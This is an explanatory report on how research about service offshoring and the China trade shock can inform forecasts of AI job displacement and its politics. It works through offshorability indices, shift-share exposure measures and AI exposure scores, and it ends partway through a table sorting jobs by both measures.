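# Offshorable Work and Trade Shocks as Guides to AI Job Loss and Its Politics

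## The comparison and the terms it depends on

Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to the firm's own foreign branch or to a different company. Outsourcing means giving work to another company, which may be in the same country. Manufacturers offshored first, with parts and assembly. Cheap communications later let firms offshore bookkeeping, programming and customer calls, and economists began to score occupations for offshorability. A job is offshorable if someone abroad could do it without much loss of quality, whether or not any firm sends it there. The best-known result of this scoring is the economist Alan Blinder's forecast of a large wave of service offshoring.

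Other economists studied trade in goods. Between 1991 and 2007, yearly US imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, in 2007 dollars, while the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) traced the imports to the places that made competing products and estimated that the imports caused about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. The import surge and the job losses that followed are now called the China shock.

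Now that AI can do a good deal of office work, people look to both bodies of research for a forecast, because in each case a buyer of labor finds that someone or something outside the present workforce will do the work for less. Knowing who lost their jobs last time, where they lived and how they voted afterwards might help economists roughly predict the effects of AI.

People who compared AI to the China shock in 2026 drew opposite lessons. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks that AI is repeating the China shock and that this is good news. He points out that overall US unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and that cheap Chinese inputs made American manufacturers more productive, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘The gains will be substantial’*. He expects AI to create more jobs than it removes. Bhaskar Chakravorti,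 dean of global business at Tufts University, used the same history to predict that a "wired belt" of knowledge-work cities would revolt politically as the Rust Belt did, according to Angelo (2026) in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*. Franz (2026), an economist at the investment firm Capital Group, warned in *Is AI the new China Shock?* that AI could worsen the inequality and polarization that the China shock left behind. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, concluded in *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) that the differences between the two shocks are reasons to worry less.

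Slok and Chakravorti disagree less about the past than it seems. Slok looks at national totals and Chakravorti at particular cities, and the China shock was mild in the national totals but severe in particular towns. In much of the public argument, people likewise pick the part of the record that suits their forecast, so it helps to examine the parts of the comparison separately.

### Five premises

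Anyone who reasons from offshoring and the China shock to AI job loss and its politics relies on five separate claims:

1. The jobs that firms could send abroad are the same jobs that AI can do.
2. Workers in exposed jobs go on to lose them.
3. The losses fall heavily on a few places.
4. Workers who lose their jobs stay in the same place and the same line of work.
5. Job losses change how people vote.

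Each of these claims can be false while the other four are true. Shirt sewing moved abroad easily, but a chatbot can't do it, so the overlap between offshorable and AI-exposed jobs has to be measured job by job. Job losses could be large but spread thinly across the country. No town would then resemble a furniture center whose factories had closed, though voters everywhere might still punish the party in office. Workers might move or retrain within a year, leaving little lasting damage to be angry about. Or they might suffer badly but blame immigrants or not vote.

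Public discussion most often skips the step from exposure to job loss, which takes a few terms to explain. A task is a single activity within a job, and economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist, in an example from *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), reads X-rays but also consults with patients, manages staff and keeps up with research. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Workers in a highly exposed occupation may gain or lose, depending partly on complementarity, which is the degree to which AI makes a worker's remaining tasks more valuable instead of replacing the worker.

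Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping that computers seemed likely to take over. Accounting software took over the filing and arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations to people. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks of tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving people to count items and stock shelves. Almost anyone could do that work, so employment grew by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent.

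The pattern holds beyond these two occupations, which were chosen to illustrate it. Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found that when a job came to require more expertise, its wages tended to rise and its employment to shrink. The reverse tended to happen when the required expertise fell. An exposure score alone is therefore not enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall. Autor made a similar point about AI to Mounk in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, saying that an exposed job may become simpler, with more people doing it for less pay, or more specialized, with fewer people doing harder work.

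### Three routes to job loss

In this report, displacement means a fall in the demand for workers because something else does their tasks. It includes both layoffs and cases where a firm stops replacing people who leave. Import competition, offshoring and automation can all cause displacement, but they affect employers differently.

Suppose an American firm makes chairs at a cost of $100 each, of which $20 pays for office tasks such as invoicing and answering customers. A Chinese manufacturer begins to sell an equally good chair for $70, and the American firm loses customers. Because it sells fewer chairs, it needs fewer carpenters, packers and invoice clerks. If it cannot match the price, it closes and all its workers lose their jobs. This is import competition, in which a foreign product replaces the firm's own and the firm cuts jobs because its sales fall.

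Suppose instead that no rival appears, and the firm finds an office abroad that will do the $20 of office tasks for $10. The clerks lose their jobs, but a chair now costs $90 to make. The firm can lower its price, sell more chairs and hire more carpenters. It can also keep the saving as profit, in which case the carpenters gain nothing. The arithmetic is the same with automation, except that the $10 goes to a software company and no foreign clerk takes over the work.

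Offshoring and automation are much alike from the employer's point of view, at least, but they differ in which tasks they can take over. A clerk abroad can do most of what a clerk at home can do, subject to language, law and time zones, while software does some of a clerk's tasks well and others badly.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, worked out the offshoring case as a formal model. Production in the model consists of many tasks, some easier than others to do at a distance, and firms send a task abroad when the saving in wages outweighs the cost of doing it remotely. Suppose remote work becomes cheaper for low-skill tasks. This affects the wages of low-skilled workers at home in three ways:

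- Firms save money on low-skill tasks, which makes the remaining low-skilled workers more productive and pushes their wages up.
- In a country large enough to affect world prices, the goods that rely most on low-skilled labor become relatively cheaper, which pushes those wages down.
- Workers whose tasks have gone abroad need other work, and where wages respond to the supply of labor, this too pushes them down.

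In the simplest version of the model, a small economy makes two goods and only the cost saving remains. Cheaper offshoring then works like a technical advance that makes each low-skilled worker more productive, so low-skilled workers' real wages must rise. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this result surprising. In a version with one good, the saving is small when firms offshore few tasks, and it can outweigh the effect of the extra job-seekers only once offshoring is extensive.

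In the model, displaced workers move into other jobs as wages adjust. Autor and colleagues found that this did not happen smoothly after the China shock, when unemployment rose and people left the labor force in the places most exposed to imports. Economists who study automation have also been less optimistic. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates the gain in productivity from the displacement effect, which arises when capital takes over tasks that labor used to do. In this framework, automation always lowers labor's share of the value that firms produce, and it can lower total demand for labor even while productivity rises. The two effects push labor demand in opposite directions, and theory alone does not determine which is larger.

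### Why employers may see AI differently

Autor, a leading researcher on the China shock, does not expect AI to repeat it. He explained why in a January 2026 *Noema* interview with Nathan Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. He said the China shock hit particular towns that made furniture, textiles or toys, while AI's effects will be spread widely. Millions of clerical jobs have already disappeared, he observed, but no one talks about a clerical shock because "there is no clerical capital of America". Chinese competition also eliminated whole industries at once, whereas he expects AI to change tasks within industries that survive.

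Autor's remaining point is that the two shocks affect employers differently. He said that all firms except very large multinationals experienced Chinese competition simply as prices falling below their costs. On a 2025 podcast quoted by Rogelberg, he had called it a "pure negative competitive shock". But many firms will experience AI as a rise in productivity, because they can produce the same output with fewer inputs. Autor still expects AI to displace some workers, even as their employers welcome it.

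This matters more for the politics than for the number of jobs. When Chinese chairs arrived, the factory owner and the carpenters both lost, and both had reason to ask for a tariff. An owner who replaces clerks with software has no such complaint and would probably oppose a law against it. A forecast based on the politics of trade will wrongly expect employers to join workers in seeking protection.

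The contrast is slightly overstated. Many American firms gained from China by buying cheaper parts there, which is the fact Slok builds on, and AI can also hurt firms by taking their customers. If a translation agency's customers start using a chatbot, the agency loses sales as the chair maker did, and its owner will not welcome the gain in productivity. Franz makes a similar comparison between the pressure that AI puts on the price of cognitive work and the pressure that Chinese factories put on the price of goods. Autor's claim applies to many firms, especially those that buy AI to do tasks for them, but it fits badly where AI can supply a firm's product directly.

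### Measuring how hard a shock hits a place

Much of what economists know about the China shock comes from comparing places, and studies of AI now use the same method. The usual unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. It approximates a local labor market better than a county or a state does, because people look for work within commuting distance, largely regardless of county lines. Researchers used commuting records from the 1990 census to divide the United States into 741 zones, and Autor and colleagues studied the 722 on the mainland.

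Nobody records how many Chinese imports compete with the workers of a given town. Autor and colleagues inferred it from what the town made. For each industry they took the national growth in Chinese imports per American worker in that industry, weighted it by the share of the town's workers employed there at the start of the period, and added up the results:

**local exposure = sum over industries of (local employment share × national import growth per worker)**

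Suppose furniture imports rose by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country. A town with 20 percent of its workers in furniture and no other industry that competes with China would score 0.20 × $10,000 = $2,000 per worker. A similar town with 2 percent of its workers in furniture would score $200. If the first town also had 5 percent of its workers in an industry where imports rose by $4,000 per worker, its score would rise by $200. Economists call this a shift-share measure. The shift is the national change in each industry, and the share is the industry's weight in the local economy.

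The median commuting zone scored $890 in the 1990s and $2,110 between 2000 and 2007, with both periods converted to ten-year rates. The invented furniture town's score would have been quite ordinary in the second period. A town's score depended more on which goods it made than on how much it manufactured. The overall share of factory jobs explains less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Towns that made luggage or toys were much more exposed than towns that made goods China hardly exported.

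Imports also rise when Americans are buying more of everything, and a boom of that kind supports jobs at home. A comparison that ignored this would make Chinese competition look less harmful than it was. Autor and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each industry's import growth from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, where a specifically American boom should have little influence.

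To apply the formula to AI, researchers replace industries with occupations and import growth with an AI exposure score. A town with half its workers in occupations that score 60 percent and half in occupations that score 10 percent would score 35 percent. A China shock score is based on the dollar value of imports that were actually sold, while the AI score is based on what software could do if employers chose to use it. EIG, which made a similar comparison, concedes that AI has no directly comparable measure in dollars.

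The method also has a limitation that affects two of the premises. It measures only the differences between more exposed and less exposed places. If displaced workers move away quickly, the comparison understates the harm because their losses are no longer counted in the places they left. If AI removes jobs at about the same rate everywhere, the comparison will show almost no effect, however many jobs are lost.

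## How jobs are scored for whether they can be done abroad

Researchers have scored whether service jobs could move abroad by reading job descriptions, looking at where in the United States people do each job, or asking the workers. They use these indirect methods because trade statistics are too coarse to identify the jobs. In the 2000s, US statistics split trade in goods into more than 10,000 product categories but trade in services between unrelated firms into fewer than 30, according to Jensen and Kletzer (2008) in *“Fear” and Offshoring*. Researchers roughly agree on how many jobs are offshorable but disagree a good deal about which ones.

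### Personal and impersonal services

*How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) provides the best-known scores, which start from a distinction between impersonal and personal services. Workers can deliver impersonal services, such as data entry or computer code, electronically over a long distance with little or no loss of quality. They have to be present to provide personal services, such as driving a taxi or arguing a case in court. Both kinds include good jobs and bad ones. Surgeons and janitors provide personal services, while scientists and call center operators provide impersonal ones.

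Whether a job can be done abroad is a matter of degree. A professor can lecture over a video link. Blinder believed that students lose a lot that way, though he wondered whether he only hoped so, and he classed college teaching as impossible to offshore.

Economists who study computers had already sorted work by a different test. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane asked whether a task follows explicit rules, because a computer can take over a task that does. This test overlaps with whether a job can be done abroad, since simple, repeatable steps are easier to hand to someone far away. But some jobs meet only one of the two tests. Blinder gives the example of a scientist at a drug company, whose laboratory could be in India even though nobody could write down rules for the research. A supermarket cashier's job can't be moved abroad, although it consists of the same few steps repeated all day.

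### Blinder's three questions

Blinder and a research assistant, Yanliang Miao, worked from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. It describes what people in each occupation do and rates the importance of 41 standard work activities, such as "interacting with computers", from 0 to 100. They sorted 817 occupations by asking up to three questions about each:

1. **Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States?** If so, the job goes into category IV and scores 25 or less. Child care workers, farmers, dentists and taxi drivers are here.
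2. **If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the work unit?** If not, the job goes into category I and scores 76 to 100. A proofreader or programmer can work almost anywhere.
3. **If so, does the whole unit have to be in the United States?** Oil field workers and shipping clerks get a yes, which puts them in category III with scores of 26 to 50. Factory workers get a no. They must be in the factory, but the factory can be in China, so they go into category II and score 51 to 75.

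| Category | Score | Occupations | Workers in 2004 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 59 | 8.2 |
| II. Offshorable | 51–75 | 151 | 20.7 |
| III. Non-offshorable | 26–50 | 74 | 8.8 |
| IV. Highly non-offshorable | 0–25 | 533 | 92.6 |
| All | 0–100 | 817 | 130.3 |

The share of jobs counted as offshorable depends on the cutoff score. Categories I and II together hold 28.9 million workers, or 22.2 percent of the total. Blinder thought this count too strict because it leaves out travel agents and file clerks, who score 50. Lowering the cutoff to 37 includes them and raises the share to 25.6 percent, or 33.4 million workers. Lowering it to 26 includes all of category III and raises the share to 29.0 percent, or 37.8 million. Blinder's best guess was 26 to 29 percent.

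Many of these jobs are in factories. Blinder gave a standard manufacturing job a score of 68, which he called an arbitrary benchmark, and 8.6 million workers ended up between 66 and 70, about twice as many as in any other five-point band above 25. A study of office work that uses the index should exclude the factory jobs.

### Two scores worked through

To place an occupation within its category, Blinder and Miao looked at the O\*NET ratings for signs of personal contact. Blinder explains two cases in detail, financial analysts and sales managers. These are some of the importance ratings he used:

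| Work activity | Financial analysts | Sales managers |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with computers | 92 | 85 |
| Establishing and maintaining relationships | 84 | 84 |
| Selling to or influencing others | 62 | 78 |
| Working directly with the public | 28 | 74 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 40 | 49 |
| **Blinder's offshorability score** | **76** | **26** |

In O\*NET's ratings, the most important activities for financial analysts are analyzing data (96) and getting information (94), neither of which requires meeting anyone. Financial analysts scored 76 for offshorability, just inside category I, so they count as offshorable under even the strictest definition. Sales managers resolve customers' complaints and direct a sales staff, and their highest-rated activity is communicating with people outside the organization (86). They scored 26, so they count as offshorable only under the loosest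 definition.

The ratings alone hardly explain a gap of 50 points. Both occupations use computers heavily, and relationships matter equally in both. The clearest difference is in dealing with the public. Blinder had no formula for turning ratings into scores and describes the process as eyeballing the data.

He also warned against reading too much into the numbers. The scale is ordinal, so it only ranks occupations. Data entry scores 100 and medical transcription 95, which means that data entry is easier to send abroad, but not that transcription is 5 percent less offshorable or has a 95 percent chance of leaving. A researcher who averages the scores, or treats the step from 50 to 60 as equal to the step from 80 to 90, is assuming information that the scale does not contain.

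The scores also measure potential offshoring. Blinder asked which jobs that existed in 2004 could be done from abroad within a decade or two if communications improved steadily, without breakthroughs such as lifelike holograms of professors. He expected only a fraction of them to move abroad. Forrester Research, a consulting firm, tried to forecast actual moves and expected about 3.4 million service jobs to go abroad by 2015.

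### Whether other people give the same scores

Since the scores were a matter of judgment, Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently. They agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Among the 202 that both considered offshorable to some degree, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. Harvard Business School later had 901 MBA students rate the same occupations in teams. *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2009), the published version of the paper, reports a correlation of 0.60 between Blinder's ratings and the students'. The students estimated that 21 to 42 percent of jobs were offshorable, and the upper end of that range was much higher than his.

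A formula would at least give everyone the same answer. Blinder tried one, using five O\*NET attributes that suggest personal contact: maintaining relationships, caring for others, working with the public, selling, and social perceptiveness. O\*NET rates both the importance of each attribute to the job and the level of it that the job requires. He combined the two ratings and added up the results:

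**S = sum over the five attributes of (importance^⅔ × level^⅓)**

Child care workers score 84 for the importance of caring for others and 65 for its level, which adds about 77 to their total. Data entry keyers score 4 and 9, which adds about 5. A low total means a job is easy to offshore.

The formula's ranking had a correlation of just 0.16 with Blinder's own. Blinder ranked telemarketers the 8th most offshorable of 259 occupations, but they came 208th by the formula, presumably because they sell to the public all day and O\*NET does not separate selling by telephone from selling in person. He ranked furniture finishers 207th, but they came 7th by the formula, which has no item for where the work takes place. Blinder took such cases as evidence against mechanical rankings, and he is plainly right about telemarketers, though he admitted that a skeptic could take the low correlation as evidence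 against his own ranking.

*Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2010) builds a fuller index from eleven O\*NET work activities and applies it to 457 service occupations. Five of the activities, including processing information and interacting with computers, raise an occupation's score. The other six, including working with the public, inspecting equipment and thinking creatively, lower it. Many of the results look sensible, with data entry keyers ranked 7th, accountants 8th and barbers last. But wholesale and retail buyers rank 432nd, not far above child care workers, whereas Blinder gave buyers a score of 55 and counted them as offshorable.

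Jensen and Kletzer give a job a lower offshorability score if it involves creativity and decision-making, so their index partly measures how routine the job is. Blinder had deliberately left routineness out of his. Dropping those two items changed Jensen and Kletzer's ranking only slightly, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one. Collins (2010), in *Comment on "Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs"*, questioned some of their other choices. For example, "getting information" raises a job's score, but a worker may do this by searching online or by going to see someone.

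### Inferring offshorability from geography

Jensen and Kletzer had earlier tried to identify tradable services by where jobs are located, without using job descriptions. They reasoned that a service Americans trade between cities could also be traded between countries. Seattle's share of the country's aircraft manufacturing jobs, for example, is about nine times its share of the population. Local demand can't explain that, so the city must be selling airplanes elsewhere. Its share of software publishing jobs is about 18 times its share of the population, which suggests that software is also sold at a distance. Barbers are spread across cities roughly in proportion to population because haircuts are sold locally.

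They used the 2000 census to measure how concentrated each occupation is in particular cities. They adjusted for the location of demand, because services that must be delivered locally still cluster where their customers do. They counted an occupation as tradable if its concentration index, a version of the Gini coefficient, reached 0.1. About 28 percent of employment was in occupations that met this threshold. Gervais and Jensen (2019), in *The tradability of services*, later developed the approach to estimate trade costs for 969 industries. They found that these costs were higher for services on average but varied widely from one service to another.

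Blinder called some of the results bizarre. He complained that the method rated lawyers and judges 96 percent tradable and data entry keyers 7 percent. His own scores were 100 for data entry keyers and 25 or below for judges and most lawyers.

Blinder probably read shares for whole groups of occupations as scores for single occupations, such as 96 percent for lawyers. Jensen and Kletzer report that 96 percent of all legal workers, and 7 percent of all office and administrative workers, were in occupations that passed the test, and these shares match the figures he cited. He also objected to a figure of 65 percent for both farmers and postmasters, which is about the share for managers, the group that includes both in the official classification.

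The disagreement is still real. Data entry keyers fail the concentration test, even though they rank near the top of Jensen and Kletzer's own O\*NET index. Lawyers must pass it, because they make up far more than 4 percent of legal workers.

Both results have likely explanations. In 2000 almost any firm with an office might employ someone to type in data, so keyers worked everywhere, even though the typing could have been done anywhere. Jensen and Kletzer acknowledge that such work clusters only if there is some advantage in doing a lot of it in one place. Legal work does cluster, and a New York firm can advise a client in Ohio, but that does not mean a firm in Mumbai could. Collins pointed out that state bar exams and medical licensing have shaped where American professionals work, with very different implications for trade abroad. Some personal services also cluster, such as manicures and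 acupuncture, because only big cities have enough customers for such specialists.

Even when the method correctly identifies a service as tradable, its jobs may not be at risk. Trade can bring work in as well as send it out, and Jensen and Kletzer noted that the United States exported more services than it imported. In manufacturing, imports from poor countries were concentrated in low-wage industries such as clothing, and by analogy they expected only about a third of tradable service jobs to face serious competition from low-wage countries. Collins suggested that a strong cluster may even be a reason for work to stay. Blinder's index has the same limitation, since work with a high score could move to the United States as well as out of it.

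### Asking the workers

Scores for whole occupations hide differences within them. Some customer service representatives only answer the telephone while others travel to meet clients, and Blinder dealt with this by splitting the occupation into four equal parts and putting one in each category. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, tried to do better by collecting information on individual jobs. Their survey firm telephoned 2,513 American workers and job-seekers in the summer of 2008, with a response rate of 18 percent. They compared three measures:

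- **Self-classified.** Workers said whether their work could be done at a remote location. On this measure 25.3 percent of jobs were offshorable.
- **Inferred.** Workers answered several questions about face-to-face contact, how much of the work they could deliver from a distance, and how far its quality would suffer. Blinder and Krueger classified the jobs from the answers, and 27.5 percent were offshorable.
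- **Externally coded.** Trained coders read each worker's description of the job and rated it on a five-point scale. This gave 22 to 23 percent, allowing for some improvement in technology.

The totals are close to one another and to Blinder's earlier range. Any two of the measures matched on 70 to 79 percent of jobs, which Blinder and Krueger considered good agreement. But most jobs are clearly not offshorable, which makes much of this agreement easy to reach. Two people who each labeled a quarter of jobs offshorable at random would still agree on more than 60 percent of all jobs. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.19 to 0.47.

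The overlap is weakest between the coders and the workers' own classification. In that comparison the coders called 20 percent of jobs offshorable and the workers called 26 percent offshorable, but only 8 percent of jobs were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about 5 percent. Blinder and Krueger made the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was by assigning mixed answers to yes or no at random, though this can hardly account for differences like these:

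| Occupation group | Self-classified (% offshorable) | Inferred (% offshorable) | Externally coded (% offshorable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| Professional | 31 | 32 | 21 |
| Office and administrative | 30 | 35 | 41 |
| Production | 14 | 28 | 81 |

Production workers know they have to be in the factory, and many probably did not consider that the factory itself could be abroad. The coders had instructions to consider this. Managers may have made the opposite mistake. Because the question was about a "remote location", a manager who could work from home might have said yes even if nobody in another country could do the job. Blinder and Krueger thought the coders were closer to the truth in both cases. This seems right, although the coders were applying Blinder's own definition.

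The survey also found no sign that routine jobs are more offshorable than others. Among people who spent more than half their day on short, repetitive tasks, 18 percent classified their own jobs as offshorable, compared with 32 percent of everyone else. The coders found essentially no difference between the two groups. Licensing mattered much more. The coders rated 6.5 percent of jobs that require a license as offshorable, compared with 24.3 percent of other jobs. For instance, a radiologist abroad could read American X-rays, but licensing rules largely prevent it.

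### Using offshorability as a single variable

The estimate that about a quarter of American jobs are offshorable is fairly robust, but the list of those jobs varies with the measure used, and most uses of offshorability depend on the list. Anyone who uses offshorability as a single variable in a regression, or compares offshorable workers' education or pay with other workers', may get a different answer with a different measure.

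The relation between education and offshorability depends on the measure and the occupations it covers. Blinder found a correlation of just 0.08 between an occupation's score and its workers' schooling, but he calculated it only for the 291 occupations that scored 25 or more, which leaves out most of category IV and about 70 percent of workers. Jensen and Kletzer found a correlation of 0.31 between offshorability and the share of workers with a college degree. Their O\*NET index covers only service occupations, so it excludes factory workers, who would lower the average schooling in offshorable jobs. In Blinder and Krueger's survey, the inferred measure classifies the jobs of 43 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree as offshorable, against 20 percent for those who stopped at high school. The coders' figures are 26 and 19 percent, and 17 percent for workers with advanced degrees.

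The studies differ on whether offshorable work pays more or less than comparable work. Blinder found that the 5.7 million workers in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14 percent less than their education would predict, and thought potential foreign competition might already be holding down their wages. Jensen and Kletzer found that workers in tradable services earned about 10 percent more than similar workers elsewhere. Blinder and Krueger found no consistent effect on wages or layoffs. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the three studies were partly measuring the pay of different people. A data entry keyer, for example, is among the most offshorable workers on Blinder's index but counts as nontradable on the concentration test.

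Jensen and Kletzer sensibly recommend using several indicators together, but researchers also have to check what went into each one, especially when comparing it with AI exposure. Jobs score higher on their O\*NET index if they involve processing information and using computers. AI can do much of that work, so some overlap with AI exposure is built into the index. On Blinder's index, factory jobs such as welding, which scores 70, reduce the overlap.

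## How far offshorable jobs and AI-exposed jobs are the same jobs

A task is offshorable if someone in another country could do it, and exposed to AI if an AI program could do it. Work that needs only a computer and an internet connection is both, since it can go to a clerk in Manila or to a program. Manual work that can be done in any country, such as making shirts in a factory, is offshorable but not exposed to AI. Court reporting is exposed to AI because the reporter spends the day producing text, but it can't be offshored because the reporter has to be in the room.

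Offshorability and AI exposure also differ in how much of a job has to qualify. Suppose an office assistant does nine tasks at a keyboard and one at the front desk. AI could perhaps speed up the nine keyboard tasks, but the employer can't send the job abroad without finding someone else to greet visitors. A single task that ties the worker to a place can rule out offshoring while barely lowering the job's AI exposure score.

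### How economists score AI exposure

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three classes:

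- **E0:** a language model would not save that much time.
- **E1:** a language model alone would.
- **E2:** a language model would, but only with extra software built on it, such as a tool that searches the firm's records.

The version of the score that Eloundou and colleagues prefer counts an E2 task as half a task:

**exposure = (number of E1 tasks + ½ × number of E2 tasks) ÷ number of tasks**

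An occupation with four tasks in E1, four in E2 and two in E0 scores (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. American workers could do about 15 percent of all their tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent with software built on the model.

A score in the middle of the scale is hard to interpret because different mixes of tasks can produce it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) lists scores for 923 occupations, which vary in steps of half a task, as this formula implies. More than sixty occupations, including actuaries, economists and graphic designers, score exactly 0.5, presumably because raters put all their tasks in E2. An occupation would also score 0.5 if a chatbot alone could speed up half its tasks and AI could not help with the rest.

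Felten, Raj and Seamans had built an earlier index from abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET rates occupations on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. The three economists surveyed people online about how closely various applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to each ability. An occupation scores high if the abilities it depends on most are the ones closest to AI. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, apply the same approach to robots and write the calculation as a weighted average:

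**exposure = sum of (relatedness × importance × level) ÷ sum of (importance × level)**

Relatedness is how closely the ability is tied to the technology. The other two terms are O\*NET's ratings of how much the job requires that ability. Felten and colleagues standardized their results for 774 occupations, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.

Neither index separates the workers AI would help from those it would replace. In 2023 Pizzinelli and colleagues added a measure of complementarity, θ. They built it from O\*NET's ratings of working conditions, such as the amount of face-to-face discussion and the seriousness of mistakes, and from how much preparation a job needs. They reasoned that people will want a human in charge where errors are serious or personal contact matters. AI should then be more likely to assist a surgeon than to replace one, while a customer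 service agent has less protection. They therefore marked down the exposure of occupations with a high θ. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on a guess about what people will accept, not on any record of what AI did to jobs.

Exposure scores also depend on who or what does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the Eloundou rubric. The models' average exposure scores diverged by a factor of 3.6. They disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, while the results were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident in the scores for roofers and proofreaders, but less confident in those for supervisors and mixed jobs.

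Measured exposure also depends on the cutoff for time saved. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) counted any time saving of at least 25 percent as exposure. They found some exposure in 94 percent of British jobs, but only 13 percent had an exposure score above 0.5.

### A test using remote work

The closest thing to a test of the overlap is Gallacher's *Remote Work and AI* (2024), a preliminary draft whose conclusion had not yet been written. It compares the Felten scores with a classification by the economists Dingel and Neiman, who gave an occupation a 1 if people could do all of it from home and a 0 otherwise.

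Across 646 detailed occupations, those more exposed to AI were much more likely to be ones that people can do from home. Gallacher's estimates imply that an occupation with average AI exposure had about a 24 percent chance of being one that can be done from home. The chance was about 73 percent for an occupation one standard deviation above average exposure and 4 percent for an occupation one standard deviation below.

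Gallacher then added θ, which measures complementarity with AI, and found that remote occupations were less complementary than other occupations with the same exposure. Among occupations one standard deviation above average in exposure, the regression predicts a 79 percent chance of being remote for one with a θ of 0.5 and a 63 percent chance for one with a θ of 0.7. If this is right, jobs that people can do remotely are both more exposed to AI and more likely to lose out from it.

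The finding about exposure is sturdier than the finding about complementarity, as the results for larger units show:

| Unit compared | Number | Variation in remote feasibility explained by AI exposure (R²) | Relation of remote feasibility to complementarity at equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupations | 646 | not comparable | negative, and stronger after adjusting for income |
| Occupation groups | 22 | 0.75 | none detectable |
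| Industries | 247 | 0.72 | positive, but none after adjusting for income |
| Cities | 396 | 0.81 | positive, but none after adjusting for income |

With only 22 occupation groups, the analysis could easily miss a real relation to complementarity. A more serious problem is that θ and the remote-work classification both draw on O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions. Frequent face-to-face discussion raises a job's θ and also makes the job harder to do from home, so some of the negative relation is built into the measures.

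The R² of 0.75 is also weaker evidence about individual jobs than it seems. It compares averages for groups as broad as "management" and "production", so it mostly reflects the difference between desk work and physical work. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *The Jagged Global Economy*, that the white-collar share of employment alone explains 91 percent of the variation in AI exposure between countries. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether developers could train AI to do them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Much of its agreement with the Eloundou scores comes from physical tasks that score low on both. Economists can infer that a remote job is probably exposed to AI, but remoteness is much less useful for judging which of two desk jobs is more exposed.

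An earlier study of Japan by Baldwin and Okubo suggested that automation and remote work were complements, the opposite of Gallacher's result. It covered the COVID-19 period, before generative AI, and measured automation by how routine the work was, so neither study is much evidence against the other.

No later study appears to have repeated Gallacher's regressions with an offshorability index in place of remote work. The closest is *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), in which Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues had three small language models rate how well AI could do each O\*NET task. The resulting exposure index had a statistically significant correlation with Acemoglu and Autor's offshorability index, but a much stronger one with the Felten scores. They don't report the coefficient for offshorability, and their index counts robots and image processing as AI along with language models.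 This is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI exposure overlaps less with offshorability than with remote work.

### Why remote work is a loose stand-in for offshorable work

A job that can be done from home in the United States may still be impossible to do from India. Licensing keeps a foreign psychologist from treating American patients by video. An advertising writer needs to know the everyday language of the ad's readers. A project manager in Bangalore whose job consists of meetings with a Chicago office would have to work through the night. An employer may also hesitate to give an overseas contractor access to payroll or trade secrets.

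Only some of these barriers also limit AI. A language model can write idiomatic English at any hour, so language and time zones do little to protect jobs from it. Licensing and trust can still limit its use. For example, a firm may be as reluctant to let software approve payments as to let a stranger do it. Some desk jobs that were hard to offshore are therefore exposed to AI, and Gallacher's remote-work measure includes them even though they are not offshorable.

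Treating only remote jobs as offshorable causes a larger error in the opposite direction, because it misses jobs that can be moved abroad but can't be done from home. It excludes every factory job, even though factory work has been moving abroad for decades. This removes many of the jobs that are offshorable but barely exposed to language models, so the overlap between offshorable and AI-exposed jobs looks larger than it is.

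### Sorting jobs on both measures

Jobs fall into four groups, depending on whether they are offshorable and whether they are exposed to AI. In this table, offshorable means a score above 50 on Blinder's index, and exposed means an Eloundou score above about 0.4, which is close to the middle of the 923 occupations.

| | More exposed to language models | Less exposed to language models |
|---|---|---|
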